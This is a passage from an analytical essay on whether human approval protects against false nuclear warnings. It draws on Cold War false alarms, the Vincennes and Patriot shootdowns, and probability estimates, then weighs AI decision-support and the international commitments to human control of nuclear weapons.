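Distrust of the warning equipment helped on the Soviet side. The satellite system had formally entered service only nine months before Petrov's alarm, and Chatham House notes that 12 of its satellites had already failed. Patriot training, by contrast, had encouraged crews to trust their system. Nuclear warning staff might also come to trust their equipment as it became more reliable.

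None of these officers was in a battle, whereas Captain Rogers was fighting gunboats and the Patriot crews believed missiles were coming at them. The nuclear forces also risked less by waiting. SAC could protect its bombers by preparing them for take-off, and the Soviet Union had planned its forces to retaliate after absorbing an attack. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair argued that American planners weakened this kind of safeguard in the late 1970s by adding an option to launch missiles during an attack.

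### Human safeguard or luck

Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 the electronics had failed but "the human part correctly evaluated" the result, and that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. Brown told Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action, but also that he considered the situation "very serious". But Congress's auditors at the GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

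The political scientist Scott Sagan made a fuller case against the official view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to the National Security Archive's summary, he treated the 1979 and 1980 alarms as normal accidents in Perrow's sense. He argued that the outcome might have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time, or if a political crisis had made commanders more nervous. He also thought the faults were symptoms of poor design, and that blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape let officials go on believing the system was foolproof.

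The documents support much of this. Before November 1979, NORAD had asked for money for a separate test computer and been refused. In March 1980 its commander reported "stringent safeguards" against a repetition, but less than three months later the chip caused the first of its three false alarms. Sagan's coincidence was also plausible. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one of them looked threatening enough to prompt a threat assessment conference. If the chip had failed that day, the sensors would have shown real launches at the same time as the false warning.

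Some of what helped was deliberate rather than lucky. Engineers had built the warning system around two kinds of sensor, and an alarm had to pass through several levels before it reached the president. NORAD had apparently learned something from the previous November, because it did not launch fighters in June 1980. Afterwards it changed the filler message and added a screen showing what it was sending to the other posts. Even if a Soviet test had coincided with the chip's failure, officers could still have checked where the missiles were heading.

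Sagan seems right that officials learned too little from the first alarm, and the senators seem right that the June alarms remained several steps from war. The staff's judgment probably deserves less credit than either Brown or the senators gave it, because most trained officers who could see that no sensor had detected an attack would have rejected the report. Petrov had weaker evidence for rejecting his alarm, so his decision depended more on his own judgment.

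### A record without a nuclear war

The Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns became case studies because somebody fired, whereas a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to study it. The surviving record of nuclear false alarms will therefore contain few or no complete failures, however good or bad the warning staff were. Because of this selection effect, comparing Petrov with the Patriot crews may exaggerate the difference between nuclear and air-defence staff.

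Even without this bias, the number of cases is small. Staff rejected all five alarms counted here (November 1979, 3 and 6 June 1980, September 1983 and January 1995). If they had a 45% chance of accepting each one, they would still reject all five about one time in 20. This calculation assumes the alarms were independent and equally convincing, which they were not. Accepting a warning also would not necessarily have led to a launch.

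Smaller failures are better evidence because people survive to report them. Strategic Air Command's duty controllers had bombers' engines started twice in four days because of false data. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Podvig reports that all of them recognised the mistake except one division, which put its unit on alert. That is an error rate of roughly 3%, for an order that did not involve launching anything.

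These records also contain no real attack, so they cannot show whether staff would have believed a correct warning. Staff who dismissed every alarm would have the same perfect record. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause a real one "to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers who had handled the stray data so well could have coped if a real attack had followed it.

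## What the two cases imply for nuclear warning

Nobody has launched nuclear weapons on a false warning, so anyone who wants to know how it might happen has to reason partly from other systems. Kania argued in this way, from the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries to the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in early warning. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon working group on autonomous weapons policy, made related points in a January 2025 debate in Washington, reported in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*. Together, their points support this argument:

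1. In the shootdowns, a person could have refused to fire, but the check failed because people trusted a machine's wrong assessment.
2. They trusted it because they had little time, little other information and a habit of relying on the equipment. None of these conditions is peculiar to air defence.
3. People who judge a nuclear warning also have only minutes, and nearly everything they know about the attack comes from sensors and computers.
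4. A more capable warning system, such as one using AI, would be right day after day in peacetime, so people would come to trust it more.
5. A real nuclear crisis would differ from peacetime in ways that nobody can fully test, so the system might fail just when people trusted it most.
6. Nobody can undo a nuclear launch, so even a very low rate of failure is too high.

Therefore, requiring a person's approval is not by itself an adequate safeguard against a false nuclear warning.

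Kania wrote that having a person notionally "in the loop" is not enough, but the success she described was the work of a person, Petrov. She doubted that people would keep acting like Petrov as they grew used to relying on algorithms.

### The argument without the Vincennes premise

The opening premise is wrong about the Vincennes, because Aegis never identified the airliner as a fighter and its recorded data were correct. Of the Patriot cases, only the Tornado's loss is a clear example of people accepting a wrong classification and firing because of it. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case believed the computer's report, but he seems to have meant only to prepare the launchers.

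More broadly, the person with authority in all three losses relied on an assessment they had not made themselves, and either did not check it or had no good way to. The assessment came from shipmates on the Vincennes and from a computer in the Patriot cases.

With this premise, the argument is about dependence rather than automation, so it is more relevant to a national leader. A president or prime minister is further from the sensors than Captain Rogers was, and has to rely on other people's summaries of the sensor data. However, the prediction about AI loses some support, because the Vincennes's crew would have done better to rely more on the machine. Someone could fairly cite the shootdown in favour of AI, since software that compared the spoken reports of a descent with the recorded altitude might have caught the error.

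The conclusion must also be as modest as Kania's. The three shootdowns prove that human approval can fail, but they don't show how often it does. They fall well short of showing that it adds almost nothing to nuclear warning.

### From a missile launch to a national leader

The American system of 1980 is the best-documented example of how a warning gets from sensors to a national leader, and the sequence is probably similar in any country with both satellites and radars. A satellite detects heat, and a computer compares the signal with what a rocket launch should look like, classifies it and estimates where the missile is going. Duty officers then check the equipment and the other sensors and decide how confident they are. If they remain worried, they bring senior commanders into a conference call, and then the national leader. In the United States, officers would relay the president's order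 down the chain of command by voice.

Sarah Mineiro, Scharre's opponent in the debate, pointed out that an intercontinental missile takes at most half an hour to arrive. Published accounts of past alarms give some idea of how people have used that time.

| Stage | Documented time | How the human check could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detection | Up to about 30 minutes before impact | Nobody has approved anything yet |
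| Confidence assessment | Under 5 minutes (Petrov, 1983); 8 minutes (NORAD, November 1979) | Officers accept a wrong classification or misread correct data |
| Preparation of forces | Under 2 minutes (bomber crews, June 1980) | An order has an effect its giver has not noticed |
| Radar detection | Up to 15 minutes before impact (Soviet radars) | Officers misread a real object |
| Conference | No typical figure | Participants treat a colleague's guess as sensor data |
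| Leader's decision | Whatever time remains | The leader inherits any earlier error |

These stages overlap, and the times come from different countries and alarms, so the times cannot be added together to make one timetable. Submarine-launched missiles can also arrive much sooner.

Officers are most likely to accept a wrong classification in the minutes when only satellites can detect an attack. Like the crew that shot down the Tornado, they would have a computer's classification and little to compare it with. They could still consider whether the reported attack made sense, as Petrov did.

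Once a radar has detected something real, as it had when Norway launched a research rocket in 1995, the main danger is misreading correct data. Even when the measurements are accurate, somebody still has to decide what the object is and whether it is a threat.

The conference resembles the Vincennes's combat centre more than a Patriot control van. Breaking Defense describes real military operations centres as labour-intensive, with staff often typing in information by hand or passing it on over secure phones. An officer might tell the conference that an attack is "probable" based on one reading. If two commanders repeat the word, the leader hears three people agree, though all three are relying on the same reading. The F-14 label spread in much the same way, moving through the Vincennes in about a minute and reaching the task force commander.

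Commanders could repeat the error in the F/A-18 case when they prepare their nuclear forces. The tactical director ordered the launchers readied without realising that this removed the last barrier to firing. The Soviet "preliminary command" also removed a barrier, by making it technically possible to transmit a launch order. The parallel is limited because someone would still have had to give that order. But a leader who issued the preliminary command merely as a precaution would have left fewer people able to stop a mistake.

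### A leader with sole authority

An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. This sole authority settles who makes the decision, but it gives the president no information that the warning staff lack. The chance of a mistaken launch depends on both:

P(launch on a false warning) = P(false warning) × P(staff endorse it) × P(leader orders a launch, given the endorsement)

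The leader controls only the last term, and by then the staff's judgment has already shaped what the leader hears. A president who is told that officers have "high confidence" may not know whether that confidence rests on two kinds of sensor or on one person's reading of a screen. Rear Admiral Less was in this position when he approved the engagement of Flight 655 based on the crew's mistaken reports.

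A leader can contribute knowledge of the political situation, which a duty officer often lacks. If relations are calm and the other government is answering the phone, a surprise attack is very unlikely, and a leader who gives this proper weight is a check on false warnings. In an acute crisis, knowing the political situation would make a false warning more believable.

### Where nuclear warning differs from air defence

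More people check a nuclear warning than checked the false Patriot tracks. But extra people help little if they all rely on the same source, as happened with the officers who could have stopped the Vincennes from firing.

A more important difference is that nuclear warning can draw on a second kind of sensor, which the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked. But on the published Soviet figures, a leader who waited for radar to confirm a satellite warning would lose about 15 of the 30 minutes that satellites might provide.

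Even two kinds of sensor protect against only some errors. A fault in the equipment that sends their data to the screens could corrupt both sets. A second sensor also would not have helped much with the Norwegian rocket, because a satellite and a radar can both correctly detect a rocket that is no threat. Officers would then need other evidence, such as the rocket's course or advance notice of the launch.

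A Patriot crew that waited risked being hit by the missile on its screen, whereas a warning officer who takes another minute to check usually puts nobody's life at immediate risk. Knowing that his report could start a nuclear war also gives him strong reason to be careful. But the tolerable rate of error is far lower for nuclear warning. The Army kept using Patriot after two of its 11 engagements in Iraq turned out to be wrongful. Nuclear warning could be a hundred times safer than that per alarm and still be much too dangerous.

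A Patriot operator can also abort an interceptor in flight, though nobody did so in time to save the F/A-18. But a country that launches a nuclear ballistic missile by mistake cannot recall it.

### How likely a warning is to be real

The arithmetic of Patriot's false labels applies even more strongly to nuclear warning, because nuclear attack is so rare. Between January 1979 and June 1980, American officers held four threat assessment conferences, all over false warnings, or about 2.7 a year. If the chance of a real attack was one in 1,000 a year and the system was certain to detect it, there would have been an average of 0.001 real warnings a year and 2.7 false ones. About one serious warning in 2,700 would have been real.

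Further evidence changes these odds by a simple rule:

New odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the attack is real ÷ chance of seeing it if the warning is false)

A second officer who looks at the same screen and has heard the first officer's opinion might endorse 99% of the real warnings and 90% of the false ones that his colleague has endorsed. His endorsement would then multiply the odds that a warning is real by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. If a radar confirms 95% of real attacks but only one false warning in 1,000, its confirmation multiplies those odds by 950.

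The table gives the resulting chance that an attack is real. The crisis column assumes a 1% chance of attack on that day and the usual rate of false warnings. All the inputs are invented except the rate of false warnings in 1979–80.

| Evidence | Ordinary times | Acute crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One serious warning | 0.04% | 58% |
| A second officer endorses it from the same data | 0.04% | 60% |
| An independent radar confirms it | 26% | 99.9% |
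| The radar should have detected the attack but has not | 0.002% | 6% |
| The radar confirms it, but 5% of false warnings affect both sensors | 0.7% | 96% |

In ordinary times, the warning would probably be false even if the radar confirmed it. Staff who reject nearly every warning then are being sensible, but their record is weak evidence of how they would judge a warning in a crisis. In the crisis column, the first warning is more likely real than false, and the second officer hardly changes that. If the radar detects nothing, the chance that the warning is real falls to 6%.

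The last row shows how much the value of the radar's confirmation depends on the sensors failing separately. If one false warning in 20 comes from a cause that affects both sensors, the confirmation multiplies the odds by about 19 instead of 950. A crisis would probably make shared causes more common, since both sides would be moving forces, holding exercises and perhaps firing conventional missiles. It might also raise the rate of false warnings.

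A second signature is more useful when the first person may have misread the data. On the Vincennes, a second man who looked at his own console before hearing anyone's opinion might well have noticed that the airliner was climbing. But he would have been no help against a false track, because both men would have been reading the same sensor.

Leaders still have to decide what to do about the remaining uncertainty. A 6% chance that missiles are on the way is a terrible risk to live with for 15 minutes. That risk is easier to bear for a country whose submarines could retaliate after an attack than for one that expects to lose its weapons on the ground.

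### The case for AI in warning

Neither speaker in the 2025 debate wanted a computer to decide on a launch, but they disagreed about whether AI should help people assess an attack. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, had argued the previous autumn that advanced AI and data analysis would "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who had also worked at the defence company Anduril, gave the practical reason that the president loses every minute staff spend working out what is happening. AI could recognise a missile and calculate its path sooner, so the president would have more time to think.

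Faster software cannot make a missile rise above a radar's horizon any earlier, so the most useful confirmation would come no sooner. But it could make waiting for that confirmation more practical. If the radar detects the missile 15 minutes before impact and staff need eight minutes to assess it, the leader has seven minutes left. If AI cut the assessment to two minutes, the leader would have 13. These figures exclude the time needed to transmit orders, but they show how Mineiro's claim could be true.

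However, speakers at a forum in New York in November 2026 warned that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to weigh their options and defuse a crisis, according to *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026). Armed forces usually value speed because it lets them act before an opponent does, so a president with faster analysis might face pressure to decide faster instead of using the saved minutes to deliberate. Whether AI lengthens or shortens deliberation will therefore depend mostly on the procedures around it.

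More time would not guarantee better checking either. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran its branches. Officials there accepted the system's errors despite substantial evidence that it was wrong, even though they were not under the time pressure of an approaching missile.

AI might do more good by catching mistakes. A program could warn a conference that all its participants were relying on the same reading, or that a spoken summary disagreed with the sensor data. The errors of June 1980 included impossible combinations of numbers on different screens, which ordinary software could have flagged. Such a tool gives people reasons for doubt and leaves the assessment to them, so it carries less risk of automation bias than one that announces an attack. It could still do harm if staff assumed that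 nothing was wrong whenever it raised no alert.

### What peacetime performance can prove

Scharre replied to Mineiro that there is no data from nuclear wars to train an AI system on. He also argued that AI cannot adapt to unfamiliar conditions as people can, and would probably fail catastrophically in a nuclear crisis. His claim about unfamiliar conditions was too sweeping, and it is even less accurate now that AI models are much better at problems unlike those in their training data.

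His point about data is stronger for testing. Warning sensors observe missile tests and space launches every year, so engineers have plenty of examples to test whether a system can classify a rocket. They have no examples of a large nuclear attack, and very few of intense crises between nuclear powers. If a system assessed 1,000 peacetime launches without calling any an attack, its true error rate for such launches would probably be below 0.3%. That result would not establish the rate of false warnings in a crisis, or the chance that the system would recognise a real attack.

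The lack of data from real nuclear attacks is a reason to be wary of the confidence that a long run of correct answers produces. Scharre thought that a system that worked well in peacetime could lull people into no longer thinking for themselves, then go wrong when a crisis created conditions that were new to it. The lack of data is not a reason to prefer human officers in every task, since nobody can test them against a real nuclear attack either.

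A more accurate warning system can increase the overall risk if staff come to trust it too much. Suppose AI cut serious false warnings by a factor of ten, but staff accepted 20% of those that remained, up from 1%. They would then accept twice as many false warnings each year as before. If the acceptance rate rose only to 5%, they would accept half as many as before. We don't know which effect would be larger in a real warning centre. Some extra trust would also be justified, since fewer false alarms make each warning more likely to be real.

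The best evidence that people carry trust from easy conditions into hard ones comes from other fields. Kahn and colleagues describe a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated car tended to trust other, possibly less capable ones just as much. They also quote Tesla's president, who tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and became so comfortable that he missed his exits while dealing with emails and calls. Most of these drivers had no special training, whereas warning officers have a good deal. But Kahn and colleagues found a related problem among airline pilots, whose skill at handling emergencies manually may fade as automation makes emergencies rarer.

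Modern AI also differs from the software in the shootdowns. In a 2026 paper on lethal weapons, ARI, a US policy group, wrote that Aegis and Patriot followed fixed rules that engineers could trace afterwards. A machine-learning system develops its own rules from data and can give confident but wrong answers in unfamiliar conditions. If so, the Patriot cases may understate the difficulty of supervising AI, since an officer would find it harder to learn which errors to expect. But ARI somewhat overstates the contrast. Patriot and NORAD's system both used conventional software, yet Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce Patriot's false tracks, and nobody at NORAD could reproduce the fault of November 1979.

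### Whether human-control commitments cover warning

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The promises differ in how much of the process leading up to a launch decision they cover. A government can keep a person in charge of the decision while automating the assessment that shapes it.

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made the most broadly worded commitment, to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The natural reading is that this covers warning, since warning is one of the main things that inform such a decision, but the statement does not define which actions are critical. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025, resolution 80/23) attributes the wording to France and Britain alone, though this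 does not prove that the United States has abandoned it.

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the only one of these commitments that includes China, and it covers only the decision. A government could automate its whole warning system and still comply, as long as a person gave the final order.

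American law also concentrates on the later steps. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. That principle protects against a machine launching weapons by itself, but not against a president acting on a machine's mistaken warning.

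In resolution 80/23, adopted on 1 December 2025, the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems". It also urged nuclear-armed states to declare that such systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on using the weapons. The resolution does not mention early warning. Both speakers in the American debate treated warning as part of command, control and communications, and by that definition the demand covers it. A government that defined the term more narrowly could say that warning is excluded.

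| Commitment | What people must control | Does it cover warning? |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French statement, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on use | Probably, through "informing" |
| US–China statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence act, fiscal year 2025 | Among other safeguards, the carrying out of a president's decision | Not explicitly |
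| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Command, control and communications systems | Only if the term includes warning |

The UN text is also the weakest in practice, because it does not bind governments and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations, and the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reported that the other nuclear-armed states either opposed it or abstained.

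Britain and France thus voted against a text that quoted their own policy. They were not among the five states that opposed a separate, general resolution on military AI, so they may have objected to something specific to the nuclear one, such as its repeated references to eliminating nuclear weapons. The United States voted against both resolutions, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* linked those votes to a broader American objection to global governance of AI.

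Negotiators made little progress in 2026. Earlier drafts for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty included language on AI in nuclear command and control. Only Russia had opposed it, but InDepthNews reported that the final draft left it out. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, mainly because of a dispute over Iran. In November Mexico's foreign minister promoted an initiative to ensure that people always decide whether to use weapons of mass destruction. His remarks, reported in *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (Luna, 2026), did not mention nuclear warning.

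At a meeting on 4 December, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*).

Even the broadest of these texts does not specify what a person must be able to do. An officer who endorsed every computer warning would still be "involved" in informing the decision. Resolution 80/23 mentions automation bias as something that affects an AI system's training data and design, whereas in the Tornado case it affected the people reading the screen.
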